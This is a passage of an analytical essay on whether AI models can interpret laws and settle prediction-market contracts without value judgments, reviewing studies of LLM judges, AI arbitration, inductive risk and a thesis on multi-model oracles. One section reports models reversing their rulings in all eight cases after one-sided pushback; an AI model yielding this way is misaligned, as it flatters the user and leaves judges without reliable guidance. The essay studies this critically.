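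Describing originalism more fully was enough to change the abortion answers. Under the longer description, an original meaning counts as settled only if at least 75% of the public at the time would have recognized it. Otherwise, the judge may turn to precedent, moral reasoning and other considerations. The researchers adapted the figure from Solum, who suggested a threshold between 60% and 90%. Suppose historians could show that 70% of the public in 1791 understood a clause in one way. A judge who used a 60% threshold would have to follow that understanding, while a judge who used 75% could decide on other grounds. Both would be originalists, so naming the method isn't enough to determine which of them is right.

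Coan and Surden describe the first instruction as naming no method, but it told the models to answer "based on the state of the law as of June 1, 2022". On that date the Court still recognized a right to abortion and still allowed race-conscious admissions. An instruction to apply existing law is close to an instruction to follow precedent, and the models followed precedent. Coan and Surden attribute this to a tendency toward caution in how language models predict text. The instruction is a simpler explanation, though theirs may also be right.

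According to Coan and Surden, scholars largely agree that the original public meaning of the Fourteenth Amendment, which guarantees equal protection of the laws, allowed affirmative action. Yet both models ruled against it as originalists. Coan and Surden suggest that the models had learned to associate originalism with political conservatism. The training data may also have included the Court's later decisions against abortion rights and affirmative action. In either case, the word "originalist" would have led the models to the results that originalist judges tend to reach, without the historical work that is supposed to justify them.

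The researchers then gave the models standard arguments against each answer, and both models reversed themselves in all eight cases. After a ruling in favor of abortion rights, for example, the researchers pointed out that the Constitution never mentions abortion and that most states once banned it, gave no arguments on the other side, and told the model to "rewrite your decision". AI researchers call this tendency to please the user sycophancy. A human law clerk might also comply with such a memo from a judge. Still, a judge who could get either ruling by adding a paragraph would get no guidance from the model.

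Coan and Surden meant the simulation as an illustration and warn against generalizing from it. It is also dated, since both models are more than two years old. Its most lasting result is probably that the two models gave the same answer under the same instruction, while changing the instruction could reverse that answer. Such agreement is a sign of reading, although two models trained on much the same text may also share stereotypes.

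### What would count against the law of conservation of judgment

Coan and Surden state a "law of conservation of judgment" for constitutional interpretation. Under this law, normative judgment, meaning judgment about what is good, fair or wise, can be "shifted around, dispersed, or concentrated", but when it is removed from one part of the process, "it inevitably pops up somewhere else".

Under a conservation law in physics, a measurable quantity stays the same. Coan and Surden concede that nobody can readily measure normative judgment, so their law can't be a conservation law in that sense. Whether their law is more than a metaphor depends on what one counts.

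Suppose a court hears 100 constitutional cases, and the method of interpretation would change the result in 40 of them. If the judges choose a method afresh in each case, they make 40 value judgments that affect results. If a legislature imposes one method on all 100 cases, it makes only one value judgment, but 40 results still depend on it. Coan and Surden's law therefore holds for the number of results that depend on a value judgment, but not for the number of judgments. A reader who doesn't distinguish the two can easily think the law proves more than it does.

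They could also mean only that some value judgment always remains somewhere. They come close to this when they argue that the decision to use a model is a normative choice that needs justifying. That is true, but it is also true of the decision to use a calculator for income tax. If such a choice is enough to satisfy the law, then nothing could count against the law, and it can't help anyone decide which tasks to give to a machine.

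A falsifiable version of the law would be about particular cases. Researchers could take 100 disputes, write ten defensible versions of the instructions, and give them all to several models and several lawyers. A dispute that came out differently under different versions would support the law, because whoever chose the version would have chosen the winner, while one that came out the same way every time would count against it. For example, if the Colorado house had a sergeant in it instead of the governor, the literal meaning, the purpose and the precedents would all lead to the same answer.

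Coan and Surden accept that cases like the sergeant's exist. They say that some constitutional disputes have clear and widely accepted answers, and that models might eventually help to decide them. So in its testable form, their law is at best a claim about hard cases. Their simulation supports that claim, but it used only two questions, both among the most divisive in American law.

### A car accident in Kansas or Nebraska

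The strongest evidence that a model can follow a legal rule without adding its own judgment comes from a dispute over damages for a car accident. In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave GPT-5 a case that the legal scholars Daniel Klerman and Holger Spamann had earlier given to 61 US federal judges. A woman is terribly injured in a car that her friend is driving, and a court values her pain and other non-financial losses at $750,000. Kansas law caps such damages at $250,000, while Nebraska law has no cap. The judge has to decide which state's law applies.

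The researchers varied three things:

- The court sits in Wyoming or South Dakota. Wyoming has a firm rule that the law of the place of the accident applies. South Dakota has a looser standard, which calls for the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case. Klerman and Spamann took this to be the state where both friends lived at the time.
- The accident happens in Kansas and the friends live in Nebraska, or the other way round.
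- Either the injured woman or the driver is the more sympathetic person. The details include jobs such as paramedic and drug dealer.

These combine into eight versions of the case. GPT-5 received the same findings, arguments and legal texts as the judges and decided each version 25 times. It gave the answer that Klerman and Spamann counted as correct in all 200 runs, while the judges gave it 52% of the time. Sympathy had no clear effect on GPT-5 or the judges. GPT-5 saw both sides' arguments from the start, so the experiment didn't test whether it would give in to one-sided pressure as the 2024 models did.

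The headline comparison overstates how badly the judges did. Only 13 of the 61 had the Wyoming rule, and 10 of them followed it. The other 48 had the South Dakota standard, and 22 of them chose the state where the friends lived, which was counted as correct. So 26 of the 29 supposed errors came under the standard, and Posner and Saran doubt that it allows only one answer. Under that standard, the court weighs the place of the injury, the place of the conduct, the parties' homes and the center of their relationship. One judge chose Kansas because the car rental, the accident and the long hospital stay had all happened there, which seems a defensible way to weigh the factors.

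But in 14 of those 26 decisions, the judges mistakenly went by where the friends lived at the time of the trial, instead of at the time of the accident, as the law requires. If the other 12 were all legitimate uses of discretion, the judges' score would rise from 52% to 72%. GPT-5 would still be ahead, but part of its lead would come from avoiding an ordinary mistake, which has little to do with whether interpretation requires value judgments.

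The same doubt affects GPT-5's perfect score. If the South Dakota standard permits either state's law, GPT-5 was arbitrating an open question, which it settled the same way all 100 times, and the score measures its agreement with Klerman and Spamann's view of the standard. The Wyoming rule does not raise this doubt, because GPT-5 only had to identify where the accident happened. Its 100 correct answers under that rule are good evidence that a current model can read and apply a clear rule, even in a long file full of distractions.

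Even the Wyoming rule had an exception for public policy, and two of the three judges who departed from the rule cited that exception to avoid the Kansas limit. The judges overall may have been reluctant to cut a badly injured woman's compensation by two-thirds. Only 31% of them applied the limit, compared with the 46% who would have if they had all followed the law as Klerman and Spamann understood it, but the sample is too small to be sure. On this evidence, a court that replaced its judges with GPT-5 would probably apply the exception less often. Coan and Surden could fairly call that a value choice by whoever replaced the judges, even though the model itself would have no choice left to make.

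Gemini 3 Pro matched GPT-5, but the other models scored between 50% and 92%. GPT-4.1, one of the models that scored 50%, got every South Dakota case right and every Wyoming case wrong, which is what would happen if it always applied the law of the friends' home state. It was as consistent as GPT-5, but it seems to have used the same method in both courts, even though one court's rule forbade it.

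### Whose precedent

Posner and Saran's earlier experiment, in which GPT-4o followed precedent and ignored sympathy, looks different when we consider the choice of interpretive method. The simulated appeal came from the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. The defendant was a general who had helped an army that committed atrocities, and the question was whether he was guilty only if he had "specifically directed" his help toward the crimes. The researchers gave some readers a 2004 decision in which the tribunal's appeals chamber had required this, and the others a 2014 decision in which it had not.

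When the precedent supported conviction and the defendant was sympathetic, GPT-4o upheld the conviction in all 25 runs, but only about 40% of the judges did, so GPT-4o followed the precedent more faithfully. But the experiment used two real precedents from the same court, and the researchers chose which one each reader saw. A reader with a whole law library would have had to make that choice. Neither precedent was strictly binding, so judges who rejected the one they were given were not necessarily breaking the law.

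Preparing the file involved another choice. The trial judgment was too long for GPT-4o, so the researchers had the model summarize it first and then decide the appeal from its own summary. Whoever summarizes a case can decide it without ruling on it, by leaving out a fact. Models can now take in far longer documents, but busy courts will probably still use summaries.

Posner has since asked whether the model's strictness is a virtue. Law students in the same experiment also followed precedent more than the judges did, and "Would you want law students to be judges?" he asked in a lecture reported in University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* The legal realists thought that good judges bend rules to avoid unjust results, so a model that never bends them might apply the law perfectly and still judge badly. But the judges in the war crimes case favored a defendant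 who had shown remorse. It is hard to see why remorse should affect whether he had helped to commit the crimes, although Posner and Saran note that a judge might take it as a clue to his state of mind.

### Following the law or doing justice

If judges mix law with justice, a developer might tell a model to do the same. *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence* (Katz and Zamir, 2026) tested how models handle the mixture in six experiments with about 50,000 decisions. It compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with ordinary people and legal professionals, including judges. Models told to follow the law largely ignored justice, and models told to decide according to justice disregarded the legal rules, while people balanced the two.

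Asking the models for reasons or giving them precedents made little difference. Prompting them to consider how sympathetic the parties were, or to predict what a judge would decide, made them somewhat less rigid, but still much more rigid than people. The models also varied far less than people from one decision to the next. All three models date from 2024 or 2025, and later ones may be better at balancing.

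In *Riggs v. Palmer*, a grandson who had poisoned his grandfather claimed his inheritance. A model with the habits that Katz and Zamir describe might let him inherit if told to follow the law, and refuse if told to do justice. Dworkin thought that the principle against profiting from one's own wrong was already part of the law, so he would have expected a model told to follow the law to refuse too. Whoever wrote the instruction might have decided the case by their choice of one word, without noticing that its meaning was open to dispute.

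This is good evidence for Coan and Surden. Human judges make many small adjustments between law and justice, while a model that can't balance them leaves one large choice to whoever writes its prompt. Moving the judgment also makes it worse, because the prompt's writer has to choose between law and justice for every future case at once, when the best answer would often have been a little of each.

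### Why textualists might welcome a machine

Kieffaber argues that textualists should want machine judges. He imagines a country founded in 2030, where people write the laws and a state-run model called Judge.AI applies them. Citizens can describe what they plan to do and ask whether it is legal. The answer binds the state, so if they act on it and end up in court, Judge.AI will rule the same way. He asks the reader to assume that the model is perfectly neutral and interprets words "with perfect mathematical accuracy".

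Textualists defend their method by appealing to democracy, legitimacy and the rule of law, but Kieffaber thinks these are all reasons to value predictability. If he is right, Judge.AI is what textualists have been working toward, since no human court could be as predictable. He argues that objections based on the American system of government fail because that system was largely designed to limit human error. The objection that some verdicts would be unjust is a moral one, which textualists say judges should not consider. Textualists must therefore either accept Judge.AI or admit that they are moralists.

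The best part of the proposal is that people can ask in advance. A cyclist who wants to know whether a bicycle counts as a vehicle doesn't much care whether the law already contained the answer, as long as she gets one before she rides into the park, so Judge.AI would be valuable to her even when it was arbitrating. Perfect accuracy is harder to make sense of, because if Hart was right that the word "vehicle" doesn't settle the case of the electric toy car, there is no existing answer for Judge.AI to get right.

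Predictability also can't be all that textualists want. Suppose a king answered every question in advance and always kept his word, but made up the answers to suit himself. His subjects could plan their lives around his rulings as safely as Judge.AI's citizens could. No textualist would admire the system, because the answers wouldn't come from enacted laws. Kieffaber dismisses the example of a self-interested despot because a despot could change his mind on a whim, but this king always keeps his word. Justice Scalia, whom Kieffaber quotes, called predictability "a needful characteristic" of law, but didn't call it the only one.

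A textualist can reject Judge.AI without becoming a moralist, by insisting that the answers come from the enacted text. Kieffaber could reply that his machine does take its answers from the text, by assumption. But that assumes an answer to the question at issue, which is whether a model can do this in doubtful cases. Rewording a question can also change a real model's reply, so a citizen who described her plan in slightly different words might receive different legal advice.

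### Arbitration for sale

Kieffaber also co-wrote *We Built Judge.ai. And You Should Buy It* (Gandall, Kieffaber and McLaren, 2025), which promotes an AI arbitration product called Arbitrus. The product belongs to Fortuna Arbitration, where Kimo Gandall is the chief executive and Kenny McLaren the chief technology officer. LawNext's *Legal Tech Startup to Launch AI-Powered Arbitration Service Promising Reduced Costs* (2025) describes Kieffaber as a federal judicial clerk and doesn't list him among the company's leaders. His philosophical argument should be judged on its merits, but readers should know about this connection.

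Arbitration is a private alternative to court in which the parties agree to accept an arbitrator's decision. Gandall and colleagues promise to cut the cost from $100,000 to a flat $10,000. They tested Arbitrus on 100 invented disputes and report no hallucinations, no incomplete responses and two sources that didn't support the claims they were cited for. These checks are useful, but a complete opinion with genuine citations can still depend on a contestable method, as the two answers about the governor show. The company also doesn't offer rulings in advance, Judge.AI's most attractive feature, because federal law forbids arbitrators to be partial and it is unclear whether advising one party beforehand would count as partiality.

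The American Arbitration Association has also developed its own AI platform, and Posner thinks machine judges may catch on in private disputes before courts adopt them.

An advantage of private arbitration is that the parties can agree on a method of interpretation in advance. Two companies of similar size could specify that the arbitrator must follow the literal words of their contract, even if the result seems harsh. Neither would know which of them the rule would hurt, so both would have a reason to choose it fairly. Gandall and colleagues look forward to a private legal system in which businesses and consumers "customize the set of laws that bind them". For a consumer, though, this could easily mean clicking "I agree" under a contract that the company wrote. The company would then have chosen the law, the method and the judge, and a perfectly neutral machine would only carry out those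 choices.

### Deciding the method before the case

Fixing a method in advance therefore shifts most of the judgment in hard cases to whoever fixes the method. That person may have to choose a version and a threshold as well as a name. This can still be worthwhile. A legislature has to adopt a method in public, and voters can punish it for its choice. Parties in similar cases get similar treatment, and lawyers can tell their clients what to expect. Whoever fixes the method can also spend more time and get more expert advice on that decision than any judge could in the middle of a trial.

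The trade is best when the people choosing the method can't tell who will benefit. The courts that settled on Wyoming's rule didn't know whether a future accident would happen in Kansas or Nebraska, or which of two friends would be driving, so they could ask what rule would be sensible for accidents in general. But everybody in American politics knows which answer originalist judges tend to give on whether the Constitution protects abortion, so the dispute about abortion becomes a dispute about method, with the same people on each side. A machine that applied the winning method without error would not remove the politics from the decision.

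Choosing the wrong method also does harm. When 48 judges read a standard in different ways, some litigants are unlucky, but the disagreement shows that the standard is unclear, and a higher court can step in. If one model decided all the cases, as GPT-4.1 would have done in Wyoming, they could all be wrong in the same way and the record would still look consistent. Posner says that in a close case he would rather have a human "flip the coin so we can argue about it". People can argue about a machine's ruling too, but they are less likely to if they believe that the machine only read the law.

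## Deciding when the evidence is enough

Even when a contract's writer has named the sources, defined the words and fixed the method of interpretation, the reader can still be unsure of the facts. On the day of the London drizzle, for example, the weather services disagree and the model puts the probability of rain at 70%. The contract has to pay one side or the other, so somebody has to set an *evidence threshold*, which is how probable rain must be before the answer is Yes.

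### The cost of a wrong Yes and a wrong No

A sensible threshold depends on how bad each mistake would be. Let p be the probability that it rained, a the cost of answering Yes when it stayed dry, and b the cost of answering No when it rained. Correct answers cost nothing. The expected cost of each answer is then the cost of the mistake multiplied by its probability:

expected cost of Yes = (1 − p)a

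expected cost of No = pb

Yes is the better answer when (1 − p)a is less than pb. Adding pa to both sides turns this into a < p(a + b), so the rule is to answer Yes when

p > a / (a + b).

If a wrong Yes and a wrong No are equally bad, the threshold for answering Yes is 0.5, so a probability of 0.7 gives Yes. If a wrong Yes is four times as bad as a wrong No, the threshold rises to 0.8, and the same probability gives No. The expected loss is then 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 for Yes and 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 for No.

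| Cost of a wrong Yes | Cost of a wrong No | Threshold | Answer at a probability of 0.7 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | Yes |
| 4 | 1 | 0.8 | No |
| 9 | 1 | 0.9 | No |
| 1 | 4 | 0.2 | Yes |

The sources and the model's estimate are the same in every row. The weather reports contain no information about the costs, so nobody can find the right threshold by reading them more carefully.

People who choose a threshold are implicitly judging how bad a wrong Yes is compared with a wrong No, even if they haven't thought about it. Anyone who requires a 90% probability before saying Yes is treating a wrong Yes as nine times as bad as a wrong No. The English jurist William Blackstone wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. Taken literally, that means convicting only when the probability of guilt is above 10/11, or about 91%.

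In a prediction market, a natural starting point is to treat a wrong Yes and a wrong No as equally bad. A wrong Yes gives a No bettor's dollar to a Yes bettor, and a wrong No does the reverse. This supports a threshold of 0.5, which also produces the fewest mistakes on average. But a farmer who bought the rain contract as insurance might suffer much more from a wrong payout than the speculator on the other side. Treating their dollars as equal is reasonable, but it is a policy choice that can't be derived from the weather reports.

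The choice of threshold matters only when the probability falls between thresholds that someone might sensibly choose. In a downpour the probability is close to 1, so every row of the table gives Yes.

### Whether it is possible to report only the probability

Philosophers of science have debated this kind of decision since the mid-twentieth century. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that scientists can't do their job without judging what matters. The usual arguments for this are that scientists choose their topics and have human biases. Rudner thought these were weak, because a defender of neutral science can reply that choosing a topic comes before the research and that bias is a fault in it.

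Rudner argued that part of a scientist's job is to accept or reject hypotheses. Evidence never completely proves a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it must be depends on how serious a mistake would be. We should want much better evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles is sound. Rudner wondered what probability the Manhattan Project's physicists had demanded for the hypothesis that the first atomic bomb would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had ever asked themselves the question in that form.

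Three years later, in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956), the philosopher Richard Jeffrey agreed that accepting a hypothesis would require a value judgment, and concluded from this that scientists shouldn't accept hypotheses at all. He thought they should report probabilities and let other people decide what to do.

Jeffrey's example is a batch of polio vaccine that may contain live virus. A physician wants to give it to children, and a veterinarian wants to give it to pet monkeys. The evidence that the batch is safe might be good enough for the monkeys but not for the children. If a scientist simply accepts or rejects the batch, that decision will be wrong for one group or the other. Always using the strictest standard doesn't help, since the monkeys would then go without a vaccine that was good enough for them. If the scientist reports a probability instead, the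 physician and the veterinarian can each decide based on how bad each possible mistake would be. Jeffrey has them compare expected values, which is how we derived the threshold above.

Rudner had anticipated this reply. He wrote that a scientist who reports a probability of 0.7 has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 0.7, which still requires a value judgment. Jeffrey answered that a scientist needn't accept that hypothesis either, but he considered the objection one of the most serious difficulties for his view. He also admitted that physics textbooks state laws without attaching probabilities to them.

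Rudner's objection seems to prove less than he wanted. A thermometer can show 20 degrees without anybody accepting a hypothesis. Somebody had to decide that the thermometer was accurate enough to use, but its owner can still choose when to put on a coat.

Jeffrey's proposal suits an AI system rather well. A model can answer "70%" without being told whether the user is insuring a crop or planning a picnic, and without favoring either user. Jeffrey also mentioned a solution in which the scientist makes a separate decision for each user. That would have been a lot of work for a scientist in 1956, but users could easily tell a model how bad each of the two mistakes would be for them, and the model could then give each user a Yes or a No based on that user's own values.

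### Judgments inside the probability

In 2000, the philosopher Heather Douglas revived Rudner's side of the debate in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*. She took the term "inductive risk" from the philosopher Carl Hempel, who used it for the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. Hempel thought that values have no bearing on how well the evidence supports a hypothesis but do have a place in the rules for accepting one. Douglas agreed, but pointed out that scientists run the same kind of risk earlier, when they choose a method, classify their data and interpret the results.

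Her examples come from experiments on whether dioxins, a group of industrial pollutants, cause cancer in laboratory animals. Some animals get cancer without any dioxin, so researchers have to decide how large a difference between exposed and unexposed animals counts as a real effect. A stricter standard produces fewer false alarms but misses more real dangers. Researchers can reduce both kinds of error only by running a better experiment, for instance with more animals. Officials who later read the results may never learn that the researchers made this choice, so they can't correct for it.

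An AI's estimate of 70% can also depend on choices of this kind. If one of the three weather services has a history of faulty gauges, a model that ignores this history might arrive at 85%, and one that takes full account of it might arrive at 60%. Even if users set their own threshold, this choice would still affect them without their knowing about it.

*In defence of the value free ideal* (Gregor Betz, 2013) defends the ideal of neutral advice by widening Jeffrey's proposal. Betz argued that scientists can hedge in many ways besides giving a probability. They can report a range, say that an outcome is possible, or show how the result would change under other assumptions. His model is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which has guidelines for matching the wording of a finding to the state of knowledge. If scientists barely understand a process, they say so, and they give a full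 probability distribution only when they have the evidence for one.

Douglas had objected in a 2009 book that a statement of uncertainty can itself be wrong, and that deciding it is accurate enough is another moral judgment. Betz replied that scientists can keep weakening a statement until it is as certain as the fact that plutonium is toxic. He is probably right that such a statement always exists, but it may not be useful. For example, "It is possible that it rained" is safe to say about almost any day in London, but it tells the reader little. An adviser still has to decide how much usefulness to give up for certainty, and that choice may matter a great deal to the people taking the advice.

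Advisers also can't always choose the form of their advice. Steele (2012), in *The Scientist qua Policy Advisor Makes Value Judgments*, revives Rudner's conclusion partly by generalizing his assumption about how scientists have to communicate. Suppose an official form offers only "likely" and "unlikely", and an adviser thinks the probability is somewhere between 45% and 60%. Neither word fits, so the adviser has to consider which misunderstanding would be worse.

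Blessenohl and Sarikaya (2022), in *Science advice*, compare the two positions using the example of a scientist who is 70% sure that a pollutant is toxic. Betz's view is that the scientist should make a weaker claim that she is confident of, such as that the pollutant is probably toxic. Steele's view, as they present it, is that the scientist should say whatever she expects to lead to the best policy, which could mean leaving out her doubts if they would stop the government from regulating. Blessenohl and Sarikaya object that this would let scientists skew their advice to suit their own morals. They propose that she say whatever will bring the officials' estimate close to 70%, though they acknowledge that this might sometimes require lying.

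When an AI may answer in probabilities, Jeffrey and Betz have the stronger argument about the last step, because the model can let the person who would suffer from a mistake judge how much it matters. Douglas is right that earlier choices still affect the probability, but the effect may be small, and a developer can measure it by rerunning the question with different settings.

### When the answer has to be Yes or No

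A model that settles a market can't avoid the problem as Jeffrey does. Betz himself calls the case against neutrality "very strong and convincing" if scientists have to give plain answers under uncertainty. He rejects only the assumption that they have to, but a model settling a contract that pays on Yes or No does have to give a plain answer.

Jeffrey saw that many choices are like this. A person deciding whether to skate on a frozen lake may be 80% sure that the ice will hold, but "one cannot arrange to fall in only part way". Some market contracts can be settled partway. If the probability of Yes is 70%, a platform could pay 70 cents on each Yes contract and 30 cents on each No contract. Every holder would then receive the wrong amount, though none would lose everything through a mistake.

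A plain Yes misdirects a whole dollar 30% of the time, or 30 cents on average. The proportional payout misdirects 30 cents if it rained and 70 cents if it didn't, which averages 0.7 × 30 + 0.3 × 70 = 42 cents. Splitting the money is therefore better only if one large error is worse than a larger total of small ones, which is another judgment about how much different errors matter.

The contract's writer could set a threshold in advance, for example a probability of at least 80%. If the model outputs 70%, the answer is No, and applying the threshold takes no discretion. The payout would still depend on which model supplied the probability, since one might output 79% and another 81%.

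Without a stated threshold, the model has to supply one, and its developers may never have thought about what it should be.

### Three models and 1,189 questions

In *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*, a Yale thesis published in May, Kota (2026) tested whether several models could settle contracts better than one. The experiment used 1,189 Kalshi questions that closed on or after May 1, 2025, a date meant to fall after the models' training. Kalshi had resolved 41% as Yes and 59% as No.

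For each question, a program searched the web and collected up to ten sources published no later than a day after the contract's resolution date. DeepSeek V3, Llama 3.3 70B and a GPT model then received the same sources. The thesis calls the GPT model GPT-5 Nano when describing the method and GPT-4o when reporting the results, so it is unclear which one took part. All three models are well behind today's best models. Each had to answer Yes or No, give its reasons, and state its confidence on a scale from 0 to 1.

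Kota combined the answers in two ways. In the independent version, the models voted without seeing one another's work, and the program either counted the votes equally or gave more weight to confident ones. In the debate version, each model answered, read the other two models' reasoning, and could revise its answer before the vote.

| Method | Agreement with Kalshi's ruling |
| --- | --- |
| GPT model alone | 82.34% |
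| DeepSeek V3 alone | 82.42% |
| Llama 3.3 70B alone | 81.24% |
| Independent majority vote | 82.93% |
| Independent vote weighted by confidence | 83.43% |
| Vote after debate | 76.11% |

The best method beat the best single model by about one percentage point, or 12 questions. Kota calls this gain statistically significant, but the tests in the thesis compare the ways of combining answers with one another, not with a single model. Many questions also come in pairs from the same market, and counting each of the 703 markets once lowers the independent vote's score to 81.9%.

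Results varied a lot by subject. The weighted vote was right about 93% of the time on sports and finance but only 58% of the time on companies.

The debate did surprisingly badly. Kota attributes this to confident but mistaken models talking the others out of correct answers. This happened, but the thesis's figures suggest it wasn't the main cause. The models revised only 88 of their 3,567 answers, 45 from right to wrong and 43 from wrong to right, for a net loss of two. Yet the debate version got about 80 more questions wrong than the independent majority vote.

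The revisions imply that each model was right only about 75% or 76% of the time before it saw another model's argument, so most of the drop in accuracy had already happened by then. The thesis describes the first round as identical to the independent version, but its instructions were slightly different, telling the models to decide "based only on the evidence provided". That wording could have made the models less willing to answer Yes without explicit confirmation, though Kota didn't test this.

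The answer key is Kalshi's own rulings, so these percentages measure agreement with Kalshi, just as the earlier study of Polymarket disputes measured agreement with UMA. This matters little for a football score. But on a doubtful question, Kalshi's staff had to apply their own threshold for sufficient evidence, and the study marks a model wrong for using a different one.

### Treating missing confirmation as No

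Kota describes several questions that all three models got wrong. On three of these questions, the models answered No because they found no confirmation of the event, but Kalshi had ruled Yes.

One contract was on whether the actor Glen Powell would host an episode of the fifty-first season of *Saturday Night Live*. The ten sources listed hosts of that season but didn't mention him. Some of the sources were published before the show announced him.

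Another question was whether the S&P 500, an index of large American companies' share prices, would rise above 6,699.99 between March 19, 2025 and January 1, 2026. All ten sources were forecasts from 2023 and 2024. The models answered No, reasoning correctly that a forecast doesn't show that the index had risen above that level.

The third contract required that the first budget reconciliation bill enacted before 2027 cut at least $800 billion from Medicaid, the American health program for people on low incomes. Reconciliation is a procedure that lets the Senate pass a budget bill by simple majority. According to the sources, the House of Representatives' bill would cut about $625 billion, and the Senate's version would cut over $200 billion more, for a total of roughly $825 billion. The models identified this total but answered No because no source reported that a bill had become law.

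Kota classifies these cases as a retrieval failure, an error about time and a shared bias. It may be more useful to ask how much of each mistake came from poor sources and how much from a *default rule*, which determines the answer a reader gives when the evidence is missing or evenly balanced.

A source's silence is evidence only if the source would probably have mentioned the event. Suppose there was a 50% chance that Powell had hosted, and that if he had, there was an 80% chance that at least one of the ten articles would mention it. If he hadn't, none would. The probability that he hosted, given that no article mentions him, is then

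(0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 1) = 1/6,

or about 17%. With these invented figures, No is a sensible conclusion from misleading sources, and a better search would have corrected it.

The S&P 500 case is different because an article from 2024 can't report what the index did in 2025, whether it rose or not. If the probability was 50% before the search, it should still have been 50% afterward. The search failed here too, since the program could have looked up the closing prices. But the sources it did find gave no reason to answer No. The models treated a lack of evidence that the index had risen as evidence that it hadn't.

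The Medicaid case is more like this one than Kota's label of "shared bias" suggests. The models were right that the contract required a law, not just a bill, but they wrongly concluded from sources about pending bills that none had passed. The contract's deadline was still ahead, so "not yet" would also have been a better answer than No, but the models couldn't give it.

Kota's instructions told the models to use their best judgment if the evidence was ambiguous, but didn't explain what to do if there was hardly any. In the thesis, Kota acknowledges that forcing a binary answer contributed to the errors, and recommends letting models answer that the evidence is insufficient. An AI resolver built by UMA can already answer "Too Early".

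The side that a default of No favors depends on how the question is worded, even if the default seems natural and most of the contracts in the study did end in No. Suppose the contract had instead been on whether the S&P 500 would stay below 6,700 all year. Given the same sources, a model that treated missing confirmation as No would then have paid the opposite side, the people who expected the index to rise.

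The contract's writer can prevent this by stating the default. If the rules had said that the market resolves to No unless one of the retrieved sources confirms the event, all three models would have been right, and they would only have been reading. Such a rule could be harsh on a trader who bet correctly, but the trader would know about it before betting.

Developers could also test how much each cause contributes by changing one at a time. If an answer changes when they switch the stated default from No to Yes and keep the sources fixed, it depended on the default. If it changes when they improve the search and keep the default fixed, it depended on retrieval. Some answers would probably change in both tests.

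### Why three models were barely better than one

Combining three models should have helped much more if their mistakes were independent. Suppose each model is right 82% of the time, and one model's error makes the others no more likely to err. A majority vote is right if all three models are right or if exactly two are:

0.82³ + 3 × 0.82² × 0.18 = 0.551 + 0.363 = 0.914.

So the vote should be right about 91% of the time. This is an example of the Condorcet jury theorem, an eighteenth-century result about why groups can judge better than their members. The models in Kota's study reached only about 83%, because they tended to be wrong about the same questions. Llama was wrong in about 19% of cases overall, but in 77% of the cases where DeepSeek was wrong. The correlations between the models' errors ranged from 0.53 to 0.69, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means they always failed together.

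No voting rule can correct a mistake that all three models make. If their errors were independent, all three would be wrong together on 0.18³ of the questions, or about 7 out of 1,189, but this happened about 114 times.

Kota suggests that models have similar blind spots because their training is similar. That is plausible, but the study's design must also have contributed. All three models read the same ten sources, so a bad search misled them all, as it did with Glen Powell. Giving each model its own search might reduce the overlap, and comparing the two designs would show how much of it comes from the models.

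These shared errors also make agreement between models weak evidence that they were only reading. Three models with similar training can share a tendency that many competent readers lack. A careful person given ten old forecasts of the S&P 500 would probably say that they don't settle the question. The models all answered No because they filled the gap in the evidence in the same way.

The models can even give the same answer when they interpret the question differently, and a count of their votes won't show the difference. One contract depended on whether the word "star" appeared in the lyrics of a Taylor Swift album. One of the three models took this to be about a performer named Star and answered No because it found none. The other two looked for the word, didn't find it in the sources, and also answered No. Kalshi ruled Yes.

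### Deciding when to ask a person

Agreement is still a useful signal that an answer will match Kalshi's. Kota split the questions by whether the three models agreed and whether their average confidence was above or below the median of 0.91.

| Models' answers | Average confidence | Questions | Majority's agreement with Kalshi |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unanimous | High | 563 | 97.87% |
| Unanimous | Low | 415 | 75.42% |
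| Split | High | 46 | 56.52% |
| Split | Low | 165 | 58.18% |

Kota proposes automatically accepting the models' answers when they are unanimous and high-confidence, and sending the other questions to people. The models would then handle 47% of the questions with 97.87% accuracy, or about 12 mistakes in 563. Accepting every unanimous answer would cover 82% of the questions, but accuracy would fall to 88%. Because Kota chose the cut-off and measured its accuracy on the same questions, accuracy might be a little lower on new ones.

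The table also shows a risk in applying a threshold to a model's stated confidence. On 46 questions, the models contradicted one another while reporting an average confidence above 0.91. At least one of them must have been wrong each time, usually with high stated confidence. Jeffrey's proposal needs calibrated probabilities, meaning that about 90% of the claims given a probability of 0.9 are true. A developer would have to check this against past results before relying on a model's stated confidence.

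The platform needs a threshold for escalating a question to a person. If a wrong settlement costs L, a human review costs c, and reviewers are always right, a review is worth its cost when the chance of a mistake is greater than c/L. If a mistake costs $1,000 and a review costs $50, the cut-off is 5%. The unanimous, high-confidence answers are wrong about 2% of the time, so the platform should accept them. The other unanimous answers are wrong about 25% of the time, so it should send them to a person. If a review cost $300, the cut-off would be 30% and accepting those answers too would be cheaper, but some traders would lose money to mistakes that a review would have caught.

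How much a reviewer can help depends on why the model was unsure. The reviewer can settle the S&P 500 question by looking up the closing prices, but may find nothing more to look up for the London rain question and will then need a threshold, just as the model did.

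## When human annotators disagree about the right label

Annotators often disagree about the right label, and a developer has to decide what to do about it before training the model. A reviewer's decision on a doubtful contract determines who gets paid on that contract, but an annotator who settles a doubtful training item may help decide how a model answers similar questions for millions of people, none of whom will know that the item was doubtful.

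### One conversation from guideline to model

In a conversation from DICES, a public dataset about chatbot safety, a user argues that the Earth is flat and surrounded by a wall of ice. The chatbot answers kindly, says something encouraging about the wonders of nature, and changes the subject by asking whether the user has seen Mount Everest. The dataset has 350 conversations, and 123 people judged the safety of each one.

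Whoever wrote the instructions made the first choice, which was to have annotators judge only the chatbot's replies. The user's false claims therefore shouldn't have counted against the chatbot. But it was unclear from the instructions whether changing the subject is a good enough response to a false claim.

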